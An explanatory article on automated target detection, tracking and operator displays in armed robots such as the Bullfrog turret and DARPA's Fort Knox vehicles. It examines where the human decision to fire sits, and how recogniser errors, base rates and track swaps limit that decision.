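# Automated targeting in armed robots with a human decision to fire

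## What an armed robot does between seeing a target and firing

An armed robot is an uncrewed vehicle or mount that carries a weapon. A person controls or supervises it from a distance. Many carry a remote weapon station, a powered gun mount with cameras that someone operates using a screen and hand controls. Armies fitted these stations to crewed vehicles so that the gunner could sit under armour instead of standing in an open hatch, and the same mount works on an uncrewed vehicle. The operator is the person who watches the robot's sensor picture and can order it to fire.

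Earlier armed robots did very little by themselves. Armies have sent remote-controlled machines to war for years, and Warrior Maven, a defence news site, describes them as weapons under human control, with no machine making any determination about lethal force. Image-recognition software now does much of the watching and aiming. *Army Robots Hunt Tanks In Project Convergence* (Breaking Defense, 2020) covers an exercise in the Arizona desert in which two US Army scout robots could drive cross-country, pick out "enemy" forces and open fire, though a human still decided whether to shoot. How much that decision matters depends on what the software has done beforehand.

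Cheap drones have made automated targeting more pressing. An Iranian Shahed drone costs around $35,000, and some of the missiles that shoot it down cost about $4 million each, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). Machine-gun ammunition is far cheaper, but a small drone in flight is hard to hit with a gun aimed by hand. Bullfrog, a turret from the Texas firm Allen Control Systems, is one attempt to solve this with software. It weighs about 300 pounds without ammunition and holds an M240, a belt-fed machine gun that the US military already uses. In July 2026 the firm announced that the Marine Corps had chosen Bullfrog for its Light Marine Air Defense Integrated System, or L-MADIS. Breaking Defense (2026) describes L-MADIS as two small all-terrain vehicles, one for command and one with electronic-warfare equipment against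 drones.

### The steps, and who performs them

Soldiers often call the sequence from first sighting to strike the "kill chain". Armed forces divide it in different ways, but nine steps are enough to show which work has moved from people to machines.

The process begins with detection, which means noticing that something of possible interest is present. On an older remote weapon station, the operator swept the camera across the landscape and watched the screen, and no software caught what the operator missed. On Bullfrog, software searches the picture instead. Il Giornale's *Il “cannone robot” dei Marines contro gli sciami di droni* reports that the turret's own sensors are passive, meaning they take in images and send out no radar signal that an enemy could pick up. As a result, the turret working alone can find only what its cameras can see.

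Classification assigns the detected object to a type, such as person, truck or drone. Identification establishes which specific object it is or which side it belongs to, and therefore whether it may be attacked. Operators used to do both by eye, with help from radio reports and knowledge of where their own side was. Software can now classify objects by matching images against patterns learned from examples. Identification is harder, because two armies may fly the same model of drone. News reports tend not to distinguish the two terms. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* lists "identify" among the things Bullfrog does autonomously, without making clear whether this means more than classifying an object as a drone. The Army's ATLAS project has a more ambitious stated aim. Breaking Defense describes its software as designed to detect potential targets, determine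 whether they are hostile and aim a 50 mm cannon at them.

A track is the software's running record that successive sightings are of the same object. Bullfrog maintains the track itself. Without a track, the operator had to keep the camera on the target by hand and find it again if it went behind a tree.

The next step is selection, the decision to attack a particular object or group. With an older gun, this was hardly a separate step from aiming, since the operator selected a target by pointing the weapon at it. Software separates the two. TechSpot reports that Bullfrog presents targets to an operator for approval, and a few paragraphs later says that the AI "selects, tracks, and recommends the target". Both descriptions could be true of the same machine. Whether approving a proposed target counts as selecting it matters a good deal under US policy.

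Aiming was partly automatic well before the current systems. The operator steered with a hand control while motors and stabilisers kept the gun steady on a moving vehicle, and on many weapon stations a computer corrected for range. Bullfrog also steers the gun automatically. In company video that Military Times describes, the barrel points at a drone, adjusts briefly and fires, and the machine then tilts slightly to refocus. Against a small, fast target, the software probably helps most with steering, because the corrections are tiny and a person's hands are slow.

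Authorisation is the operator's permission to fire at the selected target, and firing is the discharge. On a gun with a remote trigger, one squeeze does both. When software holds the aim, the operator can approve first and the software can fire the gun a moment later, when it calculates that it should. The M240 fires up to 850 rounds a minute, or about 14 a second, so it matters whether one approval covers a single burst or all fire until the drone falls. Public descriptions of Bullfrog do not include this detail.

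The last step is to assess whether the shot hit and whether another is needed. The operator of an older station judged this through the same camera. Software may register that a track has dropped or vanished, but a drone that dives out of view can look much like one that has been hit.

In *Remote lethality*, a U.S. Army article on research into remote weapon stations, Army researcher Testa said that such weapons would always need real-time human supervision of what they aim at, which targets they engage, and when they fire. This covers more than approving a target at the end. TechSpot criticizes Bullfrog for reducing human oversight to one decision, which the operator may make under pressure and largely based on information from the software.

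### What the maker claims about Bullfrog, and what officials have confirmed

Most public information about Bullfrog comes from the company that sells it. Roaten, in *US Marine Corps awards contract for L-MADIS autonomous weapon*, cites a company statement of 20 July for news of the award and reports that the amount was undisclosed. TechSpot puts the initial contract at $6.2 million, a figure that Il Giornale credits to Breaking Defense. The contract is an Other Transaction Agreement, which lets the Pentagon buy prototypes outside its usual purchasing rules. So the Marines have agreed to build a prototype into their vehicles, not to field a finished weapon.

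In its announcement, Allen Control Systems also states that the Army and Navy have already deployed Bullfrog and that Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's unit for buying counter-drone technology, has validated it. Military Times and TechSpot repeat the deployment as fact. A federal contract record on HigherGov shows that in January 2026 the Army awarded the firm a small-business research contract for Bullfrog, worth up to $1,993,735 over 18 months. Il Giornale mentions another contract, worth up to $4.5 million, under which an Army laboratory is evaluating the turret on five common combat vehicles. A US Army photograph published with Roaten's article shows an operational assessment. This evidence is consistent with the Army testing the turret, but it neither confirms nor rules out that some units already use it.

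The company claims a range of 800 metres, the ability to attack drones of up to 1,320 pounds and a cost per kill "as low as $10", but it published no test results with the announcement. The $10 can cover little besides ammunition.

The July announcement calls Bullfrog an "autonomous weapon system", a term with a defined meaning in US policy, and never mentions an operator. The assurance that a person must order the shot comes from other company statements. TechSpot reports that the company insists on final human confirmation, and quotes a representative who told The Register, a technology news site, that software protections prevent "fully autonomous engagement" of designated targets, including people. According to the same clarification, Bullfrog cannot engage people autonomously "without human oversight". Oversight is a looser term than approval, because it also covers someone who only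 watches the gun and can switch it off.

Company footage shows the Bullfrog turret switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground, and its maker, Allen Control Systems, has acknowledged that it can identify and target people. In a press release about a contract for special-operations boats, Allen Control Systems (2025) promised "precise engagements at any target". The Marine Corps purchase is for shooting down drones, and the promotional footage is not evidence that Marines will use the turret on anything else. But it does show that the turret can follow other things, so the restriction to drones depends on how people set up and use the weapon.

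### Four vehicles at Fort Knox

A trial on 15 October 2026 shows the same division of labour, and more of the robot's part in it. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sent four uncrewed ground vehicles to look for targets on a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky. According to *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026), US European Command had asked whether such vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find enemy forces. The vehicles came from RACER, a programme on autonomous off-road driving. DARPA says that in tests in autumn 2025, RACER vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention, and the Army paired one with a rocket-launched mine-clearing charge. The equipment for finding targets was another payload added to vehicles that could already drive themselves.

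The operator started with a simulated tip and satellite images, then assigned the team its mission. One vehicle went ahead while three waited. Halfway up a hill, it detected a possible target and stopped for orders, according to OKDIARIO's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox*, which drew on the Army's article. A person received each detection as a cropped image of what the robot had seen. Two more vehicles moved up to give cover, and a simulated rocket struck a target about 300 yards away. The last vehicle then came over the ridge to survey the result.

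Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, told the Army that movement and detection were autonomous. "But they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," he said. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also quotes this statement. Gregory works on the project, and his official description is clearer about who approves fire than anything in the Bullfrog announcement. But it provides little evidence about performance. About two dozen military and government visitors watched a demonstration with one simulated rocket, and OKDIARIO notes that nobody has published hits, misses or response times. A further trial, with soldiers, is due in December.

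The cropped image is quick to look at and spares the operator from watching four video feeds for something that may never appear. But it cuts away the surroundings, which a person often needs to tell whether a truck belongs to a convoy or a farm. Operators at Fort Knox also followed the vehicles' movements and communications from a control room, but press accounts do not make clear how much of the wider scene they could see when they approved the shot.

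### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on these weapons usually classify them by a person's place in a "loop", the repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person acts. With a human on the loop, it can fire on its own while a person watches and may stop it. With the human out of the loop, it fires with no person in a position to intervene. These terms are common, but not everyone draws the boundaries between them in the same place.

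The labels often describe how a robot is used more than what it can do. Connector Supplier's *Armed Robots and Soldiers*, a trade article, gives the example of South Korea's SGR-A1 border sentry gun, which can reportedly fire on an intruder automatically but instead alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. If that is right, a change of procedure could move the same gun from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

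Official wording can also fit more than one label. In August 2026 the Army tried out robots for clearing obstacles at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. The U.S. Army's *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* reports that a counter-drone truck locked on to drones and shot them down within seconds. Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026) describes the project's counter-drone turret as having a "human-authorized effector" (an effector is whatever does the damage). The phrase could mean that a soldier approved every shot in those few seconds, or that a soldier authorised the turret once, to defend the vehicles around it.

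A weapon that is clearly "in the loop" may still leave its operator a lot or very little to do. The table compares an older remote weapon station with Bullfrog (as described in company statements and press reports) and the Fort Knox vehicles.

| Step | Older remote weapon station | Bullfrog | Fort Knox vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator | Software | Software |
| Classify and identify | Operator | Software, to an unclear extent | Operator reviews a cropped image; software's part unclear |
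| Track | Operator | Software | Software |
| Select | Operator | Software proposes, operator approves | Operator decides what to do about a detection |
| Aim | Operator, with a powered mount | Software | Not described |
| Authorise | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Assess | Operator | Not described | A vehicle moves up to look; who judges is not described |

Only the authorisation row is the same in every column, and it is the only row that "in the loop" describes. The label also doesn't specify how many targets a single approval covers. Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, told Breaking Defense that an officer might one day look at drone imagery and clear a platoon of robots to fire on a group of targets. The officer would be in the loop because no robot would fire before the officer approved, but the officer might not have examined each target.

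The label "human decision to fire" doesn't cover the objects that the software never shows the operator. Suppose a robot's cameras pick up 40 moving objects, the software discards 37 as uninteresting, and the operator looks at the remaining three and approves one. A person decided to fire, but nobody looked at the other 37. If one of them was the vehicle actually carrying the weapon, the operator had no chance to choose it.

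## What automated identification can and cannot establish

Software that discards 37 moving objects and shows the operator three uses a recogniser, a program that has learned from labelled pictures to find certain kinds of object in new ones. It can miss objects that matter and mark ones that don't. How often it makes either error depends on the program, a setting that somebody chooses, how rare real targets are, and how closely the scene resembles the training pictures. Some of what a person has to know before firing isn't in the picture.

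### From a picture to a scored box

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record how bright each point is or, with a thermal camera, how much heat it gives off. To build a recogniser, developers collect thousands of these pictures, in which people have drawn a box around every drone or vehicle and labelled it. The program guesses where the boxes should go, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal settings so that its next guesses are closer to the boxes people drew. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained drone recognisers with between 3.2 million and 43.7 million of these settings, and ran through the training pictures 300 times.

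The procedure picks up whatever separates the boxed areas from everything else, without anyone writing a rule that a drone has four arms. Some of these differences are accidental. Many cameras, for instance, print the time or other text onto the video, and in the tests by Lenhard and colleagues the detector marked stray characters of this text as drones.

The finished program produces a list of candidates from each new picture. For each object, it gives the coordinates of a box, a label for the object's type and a confidence score, as Lane, Holmes and Lamont Smith describe in *Target recognition in SAR images with low SWAP processing hardware*. The score usually runs from 0 to 1. Software then drops candidates that score below a chosen threshold, and the operator sees the rest.

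An identification program can only assign labels that were in its training data, so one trained only on drones will either mark an airliner as a drone or leave it unmarked. Lenhard and colleagues found that their main model repeatedly marked aircraft as drones, once while missing the real drone in the same picture.

The object also has to cover enough of the picture. The finest grid inside these recognisers has cells eight pixels across, and the same model missed about 70% of drones smaller than one cell, compared with 34% of drones roughly two to four cells across. These rates are per video frame, and a gun camera takes many frames a second, so a drone missed in one frame may be detected in the next unless the cause of the miss (distance, or a warm wall behind the drone) persists.

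### What the threshold does, and what the score means

Suppose a recogniser scores four things in one picture: a nearby drone at 0.9, a bird at 0.4, a distant drone at 0.35 and a chimney at 0.2. With a threshold of 0.3, it marks both drones and the bird. With a threshold of 0.5, it marks only the nearby drone. No threshold marks both drones without also marking the bird. Real recognisers have the same problem on a larger scale. Lowering the threshold reduces missed targets but increases false alarms, which are marks on things that aren't targets.

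A detection rate means little by itself, because lowering the threshold raises it. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the detection rate ignores false alarms and can therefore overstate performance in noisy scenes. Setting the threshold is only partly an engineering question. Somebody has to decide how many missed attackers to accept to avoid one false alarm, and the answer depends on whether a false alarm wastes a burst of ammunition or kills someone.

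A system's scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the identifications it scores near 0.9 are correct. Only then can a score of 0.9 be read as a nine-in-ten chance of being right. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee calibration, so developers have to check for it, and the result of a check in one place may not hold in another.

Results from Lenhard and colleagues, who weren't studying calibration, show how much a model's scores can differ from its actual correctness. They set the score threshold at 0.25 throughout. Of two models trained on the same pictures, the smaller missed 42% of drones and 37% of its marks were wrong, while the larger missed 54% but only 3% of its marks were wrong. When the larger model was trained on a different collection, as many as 76% of its marks on the same test pictures were wrong.

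If scores were probabilities, at least a quarter of all marks scoring 0.25 or more should be right, allowing for chance. In the worst case, a model trained mostly on greyscale thermal video was tested on thermal video in artificial colours, and only 2.4% of its marks were right. Carelessly drawn boxes in the second collection may explain part of that gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

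### When real targets are rare

Even if a recogniser has a low false-alarm rate, most of the objects it marks as targets can be false alarms. In an invented example, a robot's cameras pick up 1,000 objects in a day, of which 10 are real targets. The recogniser marks 95% of the real targets and 5% of the other objects. That makes about 59 marks, of which about 50 are wrong.

Among 1,000 objects, the system marks 9.5 of the 10 targets on average. It also marks 5% of the other 990 objects, or 49.5, so 16% of its 59 marks are correct and about five in six are wrong.

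The cause is the base rate, the share of real targets among all the objects examined. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the share of targets detected and *f* for the share of non-targets marked by mistake. Then

share of marks that are right = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

With *b* at 1%, improving detection barely helps. Even if the recogniser found all 10 targets, only 17% of its marks would be right. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% helps much more. Wrong marks fall from 49.5 to 4.95, so about 66% of marks (9.5 of 14.45) are right, but about one in three is still wrong. If 500 of the 1,000 objects were real targets, however, 95% of the original recogniser's marks would be right. A recogniser that is very reliable on a test range full of tanks can therefore be mostly wrong on a quiet road.

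This is easy to miss in test reports because two different quantities have similar names. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, defines the false-alarm rate as the share of non-targets that the system marks. Lenhard and colleagues report the false discovery rate, which is the share of marks that are wrong. In the example above, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the false discovery rate is 84%.

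A camera also doesn't deliver a neat count of objects. Every bush and every warm rock is a chance for a false alarm, so some researchers count false marks per frame instead. One false mark in every hundred frames sounds rare, but at 30 frames a second it comes to 18 a minute, unless later software filters out the ones that flicker and vanish. (These numbers are invented too.)

People can change the base rate by narrowing the search. If a radar has already reported an object coming in from the north-east, and the turret's cameras search only there, a much larger share of what they examine will be real targets. A robot searching a whole valley without such a report lacks this advantage. The base rate also affects the operator's judgement, since checking a stream of mostly wrong marks is a different task from checking a few good ones.

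### What published tests have found

Most public results use average precision, a score out of 100 that combines the share of targets found with the share of detections that are correct, across all confidence thresholds. It isn't the percentage of correct answers. Researchers also differ on how closely the box drawn around an object must fit for the detection to count, so a 60 in one paper may be a better result than a 70 in another.

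It is safer to compare familiar and unfamiliar conditions within one study than across studies. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) used US Army thermal footage of vehicles driving in circles in a desert. It trained on vehicles 1 to 2.5 km away, then tested at those distances and at 3 km. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) trained on thermal images of vehicles taken from drones, mostly from about 100 metres up, and tested on two image collections not used in training. Lenhard and colleagues had footage of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras, so they could train on footage from one camera and test on footage from the other.

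| Test | What was unfamiliar | Score, familiar | Score, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safdar and colleagues, ground vehicles | Distance of 3 km | 99.6 | 37.7 |
| Eker and colleagues, vehicles seen from drones | New collection, similar view | 63.3 | 50.8 |
| Eker and colleagues, vehicles seen from drones | New collection, filmed from 5 to 20 metres up | 63.3 | 25.6 |
| Lenhard and colleagues, drones | Camera | 69.0 | 45.9 |

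The fall in the first row came with only 500 metres of added distance. At 3 km the recogniser found 44% of the vehicles, and about half of its detections were wrong. It did best on the T-72 tank (62) and worst on a pickup truck (16), the one vehicle of the set that civilians drive. The 99.6 probably overstates the system's ability, though, because the pictures are frames from one-minute videos, and a test frame taken a fraction of a second after a training frame is nearly a copy of it.

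The drop in the Eker rows may be partly because the new collections are harder. But adding real thermal pictures from each new setting to the training data raised the scores to 67.5 and 52.3, so most of the loss in the first case, and a good part of it in the second, came from not having trained on pictures of that setting. Even ordinary colour photographs of the new setting helped a little.

Performance fell by 23 points when going from one camera to the other, but by only about one point in the opposite direction. A change of sensor can therefore be harmless or ruinous, and its effect has to be tested. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) also describes recognisers for small thermal targets as particularly vulnerable to changes in sensor, surroundings and target.

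Weather and time of day make automated identification less accurate, partly by changing temperatures. A thermal camera detects a drone because the drone is warmer or cooler than its background, and at some hours the two temperatures match. Lenhard and colleagues found that the miss rate rose from 38% to 65% in images where this happened. In another sequence, the camera automatically adjusted its contrast and the recogniser lost a drone that was still visible in the image.

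Among the recent papers, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a military trial. A group of European institutes and arms firms filmed tanks, armoured carriers, vans and people in Norwegian snow and in milder, partly rainy conditions in France, with trees and rain hiding some of them. They then tested eight families of ready-made recognisers trained on civilian pictures. The best approached an average precision of 30. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved recognition from the air but worsened it from the ground.

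An army would presumably train on its own military pictures, so this measures only how well an off-the-shelf recogniser performs. The task was also easier than it sounds, because the researchers merged all vehicles into one class. A recogniser that marked both a T-72 and a delivery van as "vehicle" was scored correct on both.

Software can tell types of military vehicle apart when the vehicle fills the picture. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) trained a recogniser to identify 15 types, including the Leopard and the T-90, from photographs found on the web. It scored 83.1 with 24 real photographs of each type and 62.9 with eight. With computer renderings alone it scored 26.6, but adding renderings and artificial photographs to the 24 real ones raised the score to 89.3. Most of the test pictures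 were close-ups, and the researchers acknowledge that small and distant vehicles are probably more relevant to an army.

### What armies and makers have not published

None of these is a test of a fielded weapon. A fielded system may do better because its makers have secret images to train it on, or worse because an enemy is trying to hide. Safdar and colleagues say that large, labelled collections of thermal images of military objects are scarce because of confidentiality.

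The public evidence is mostly scattered remarks about Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that has applied image recognition to surveillance video since 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a report that a week into combat trials the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. That figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms, and without the base rate it can't be used to work out how many of the algorithm's identifications were correct. An account of the same period republished by UAS Vision attributes the algorithm's problems on arrival to terrain with more scrub and fewer buildings than the training video, and to animals that hadn't appeared in it. The team considered the first five days of a deployment crucial for refining the algorithm. If that is still true, a recogniser is least reliable when a unit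 has just moved somewhere new.

Maven has since grown much larger, and Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that more than 100,000 people now use it. Its current error rates are not public. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early uses of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. The article's title also links Maven's introduction to a rise in civilian harm, but other changes in the war over the same years could also explain the rise.

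Companies also disclose little. Striveworks (2026) announced that its software had maintained accuracy across several Navy vessels as sea conditions changed, with retraining that takes only hours. Quick retraining is a sensible way to address the losses in the table above. But the announcement, like the one for Bullfrog, includes neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

### Decoys and camouflage

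Camouflage works on a recogniser much as it works on a person, by removing the outline or contrast that makes an object recognisable. This lowers the object's score, and if the score falls below the threshold, the object does not appear on the operator's list. A decoy supplies the features that produce a high score.

Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a US exercise in late 2020 in which troops used commercial satellite pictures and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open. For the exercise this was a success, because the inflatable stood in for a real tank. But an enemy can also use inflatable tanks as decoys, and a recogniser that labels one "tank" hasn't malfunctioned, because its label describes what something looks like. A second kind of sensor may expose the decoy, but a well-made decoy may fool both.

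### Four questions, and which of them a picture can answer

Before anyone fires, a person or machine has to determine whether something is there, what type of thing it is, whose it is, and whether it may lawfully be attacked. The table shows how far a camera and a recogniser can answer these questions for four objects.

| Object | Is something there? | What type? | Whose? | May it lawfully be attacked? |
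|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone in open sky | Usually, if close enough | Often, with some confusion with aircraft | Not if both sides fly the same model | Usually, if it is hostile |
| Tank | Often, at familiar distances | Often, apart from decoys | Not if both sides use the same tank | Usually, if it is the enemy's |
| Farmer with a rifle | Often, if close enough | "Person", perhaps "rifle" | Clothing is weak evidence | No, unless he is taking part in the fighting |
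| Soldier surrendering, or wounded and out of the fight | Often, if close enough | "Person", perhaps "soldier" | Perhaps, from the uniform | No |

The drone is the easiest of these to identify, and it has nobody on board. Open sky is a plain background, and Lenhard and colleagues found that their main model missed 22% of drones in sky scenes, against 64% in scenes with buildings and 68% in urban ones. People can also often arrange things so that knowing an aircraft is a drone is almost enough to tell which side it belongs to. If a base has closed its airspace and grounded its own drones, any drone that appears is probably hostile. That inference depends on the closure, since the recogniser only reports a drone. It fails when friendly drones are flying or a journalist's drone strays in. The arrangement also doesn't help when the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone, which is the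 most dangerous mistake in this category.

The third question is harder to answer for a tank. Russia and Ukraine both field the T-72, so even a perfect classification doesn't establish which side a tank belongs to. Painted markings help, as do electronic devices that reply to a coded signal. A recogniser might learn the markings, but crews can repaint them and mud can cover them. Once the side is known, the fourth question is usually simple, because an enemy tank in a war is more or less by its nature a military target.

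That last step fails with people. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and in case of doubt the attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. A rifle doesn't prove that someone is a fighter, because farmers in many countries carry one to guard animals or a house. A recogniser can correctly label a man "person" and the object in his hands "rifle" and still establish almost nothing about whether anyone may shoot him. That depends on what he is doing and why, which may take minutes of watching, or knowledge of the village, to work out.

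A 2019 strike in Syria shows the same gap with a vehicle. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle. The dispute is entirely about who was in it and what they were doing, which a higher recogniser score for "vehicle" would not have settled.

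South Korea's border sentry gun depends on a restriction like the closed airspace, since hardly anyone is allowed in the strip it watches. But a defector can also enter that strip from the enemy's side, and must not be shot.

The surrendering soldier is harder still, because the system can be right about the first three answers, that the object is a person, a soldier, and on the enemy's side, and the attack can still be unlawful. The law protects soldiers who clearly show that they are surrendering, or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape. A soldier can come under that protection in the second between being marked as a target and being fired on.

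Developers could train a recogniser to notice raised hands or a white cloth, and detecting either might be a useful reason to hold fire. Their absence wouldn't justify firing, because a soldier who hasn't raised his hands may be unconscious. In a thermal image taken from several hundred metres away, a wounded man lying still and a rifleman lying in wait can appear as the same few warm pixels.

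## Tracking a target and marking it on the operator's screen

A recogniser examines each video frame separately. It can draw a box around a man in one frame and again in the next, but its output doesn't record that he is the same man. At 30 frames a second, an operator who takes three seconds to decide about someone sees about 90 frames. For a gun to follow that person, tracking software must link the person's box in each frame to the one in the next. The software occasionally links boxes that belong to different people.

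### Predict, match, correct

For each frame, the software predicts where every object it is tracking should be, based on the object's last position and speed. It matches each prediction to the new box from the recogniser that fits best. It then corrects its estimate of the object's position and speed, and uses the corrected estimate to make the next prediction.

In an invented example, the centre of a truck is 100 pixels from the left edge of the picture and moving right at 4 pixels a frame, so the software predicts 104 for the next frame. The recogniser then draws a box centred on 108. Because boxes wobble a little even around a parked truck, the software might settle on 106 and slightly raise its estimate of the truck's speed. Developers choose how much weight to give the new box over the prediction. More weight on the prediction makes the track smooth but slow to respond when the truck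 brakes, while more weight on the box makes the track respond at once but shake, along with any gun that follows it.

The software matches each detected box to a predicted position mainly by distance, and sometimes also by size, colour or shape. Developers set a maximum distance, because a box 300 pixels from a truck's predicted position can hardly be the same truck a thirtieth of a second later. The software starts a new track for any box beyond that limit.

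Sometimes no box fits, because the truck has gone behind a barn or the recogniser has missed it. The software then keeps predicting the truck's position for a while, and if the truck reappears near the predicted position, the track continues. But the prediction gets less certain with every frame, so the software has to search a wider area and accept poorer matches. After a set time it drops the track. If the truck reappears after that, the software treats it as a new object with a new number, and the operator has to choose it again. This wastes time, but the gun doesn't follow anything in the meantime.

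Tweedell, in *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, a US Army Research Laboratory presentation on small arms, calls current recognition software brittle and shows two ways to steady a track. The software can use a motion sensor to hold the box at the target's last known place in the surroundings, or use the soldier's own movements in following the target to hold it at the last known place in the camera's picture. Both methods can leave a box on the screen when the recogniser no longer finds anything inside it. The operator can't tell a held box from a fresh sighting unless the designer draws it differently, for example with a dashed line.

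### How a track moves to the wrong person

A lost track is usually obvious, but a swap, in which the track continues on a different object, can go unnoticed. Swaps tend to happen when two objects pass close together, because for a few frames the recogniser detects one shape instead of two. When the objects separate, the software must match each one to its earlier track, and it may have little except its predictions to use for this.

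In another invented example, two men, A and B, walk towards each other beside a wall. The operator has seen A shoot at a patrol. B is a farm worker. The software follows A as track 1 and B as track 2. The men start 12 metres apart and each walks at 1.5 metres a second, so after four seconds they meet and appear on camera as a single shape. Then both turn round and walk back the way they came.

| Time | Where A is | Where B is | Where the software expects track 1 | Who is in track 1's box |
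|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 m | 12 m | 0 m | A |
| 2 seconds | 3 m | 9 m | 3 m | A |
| 4 seconds | 6 m | 6 m | 6 m | A and B together |
| 6 seconds | 3 m | 9 m | 9 m | B |

The software assumes that people keep walking in the same direction, so it predicts that track 1 will be at 9 metres at six seconds. It detects a man at exactly that position, but he is B. Both men are where they were at two seconds, and their boxes have been swapped.

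Suppose the operator studies A at two seconds, decides that A is a permissible target, and presses the button at six. If the system treats this as approval of track 1, the gun aims at B. The operator's judgement about A was sound, the recogniser correctly labelled both men "person", and the tracker's prediction was perfect. The log would show that the operator approved track 1 and the gun fired at track 1, with no sign of a mistake.

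An operator watching the live, wide picture could see the men meet and check again. A cropped still, like the ones the Fort Knox robots sent, would not show them meeting, because a picture taken at two seconds continues to show A for as long as it stays on the screen.

Software that compares appearance as well as position could prevent this swap if A wore a dark coat and B a white shirt. But in a thermal image taken from several hundred metres, the two men may look alike. The software could also flag both tracks as doubtful whenever they merge, and suspend the earlier approval until the operator has looked again. This takes a few seconds, which the operator may not have.

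A tracker can also swap the tracks of two vehicles, for instance when two similar trucks pass on a road and one pulls in behind a building. A swap between drones is usually less serious, because if both are hostile the gun only shoots them in a different order. It matters as much as a swap between people if one of the drones is friendly. Researchers who test trackers count these errors as "identity switches", but the official accounts of the American gun projects described below include no rate for them.

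### What the overlay shows and what it leaves out

The simplest mark is a box, used mainly to get the operator to look at a place. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, a vision-science conference abstract, describes searches through pictures of 24 items, with and without a yellow box around every item. The boxes couldn't show which item was the target, but viewers still made fewer errors on the faintest targets when the boxes were there. As the title implies, a box helps people find a faint object more than it helps them work out what the object is, so a box on a gun's screen helps much more with detection than with identification.

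A type label shows only the type the software chose, so the operator can't see which other types it almost chose. A score beside the label shows some of that uncertainty, but it may not be a true probability, and Gardony, Whitig and Okano point out that people often misread displays of probability anyway. They built simulated displays in virtual reality that labelled people or objects as a threat or not a threat and showed how uncertain the software was. A "threat" label goes well beyond a type label because it presents an answer to the question of identification.

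When several marks appear at once, software may also number them by priority. It applies a rule that someone has written, such as nearest first, and the operator sees only the resulting order. Under a nearest-first rule, an unarmed decoy drone at 200 metres would rank above one carrying explosives at 400 metres. An operator with time for only two decisions may never reach the marks lower on the list, so the ranking can determine what gets attacked even though a person approves every shot.

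Some systems also turn the camera or gun towards a cue. This gives the operator a close view without having to search, but a zoomed camera doesn't show what is happening to either side. On many mounts the camera turns with the gun, so looking closely at a person also means pointing the gun at them.

The overlay also affects how operators read the unmarked parts of the picture. An unmarked patch of ground may be empty, or it may contain something that scored just under the threshold for marking. Both kinds of patch look alike on the screen, and an operator used to reliable marks has little reason to search either.

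### What a mark does to the rest of the picture

Psychologists have measured how marks draw attention away from other things. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had 16 people, half of them Army personnel, search for camouflaged tanks and soldiers and for land mines in hilly landscapes projected on the walls of a small room. A simulated helmet display showed an arrow towards some of the targets, which turned into a lock-on mark when the target came into view. Tanks always had these cues, soldiers never did, and mines had them half the time.

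In one trial in ten, a nuclear device, which never had a cue, appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The experimenters had told everyone that reporting the device took precedence, and they made it stand out from the ground more than the other targets.

Cues greatly reduced the time people needed to find a mine. Participants also found nearly all the tanks and soldiers. The nuclear device was the most important object in the scene, but they found it only 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, and 53% of the time when it was near a tank cued by an arrow.

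The arrow may not account for the whole 19-point difference. The cued object beside the device was always a tank, which might attract attention even without an arrow. Each trial also ended once the participant had reported an object, so anyone who found the tank quickly had less time to notice the device. But an operator who fires at the first marked target may stop searching in the same way, so this part of the effect could also occur with a real gun. The device appeared in one trial in ten, which made it not much of a surprise, and a rarer object might be missed more often.

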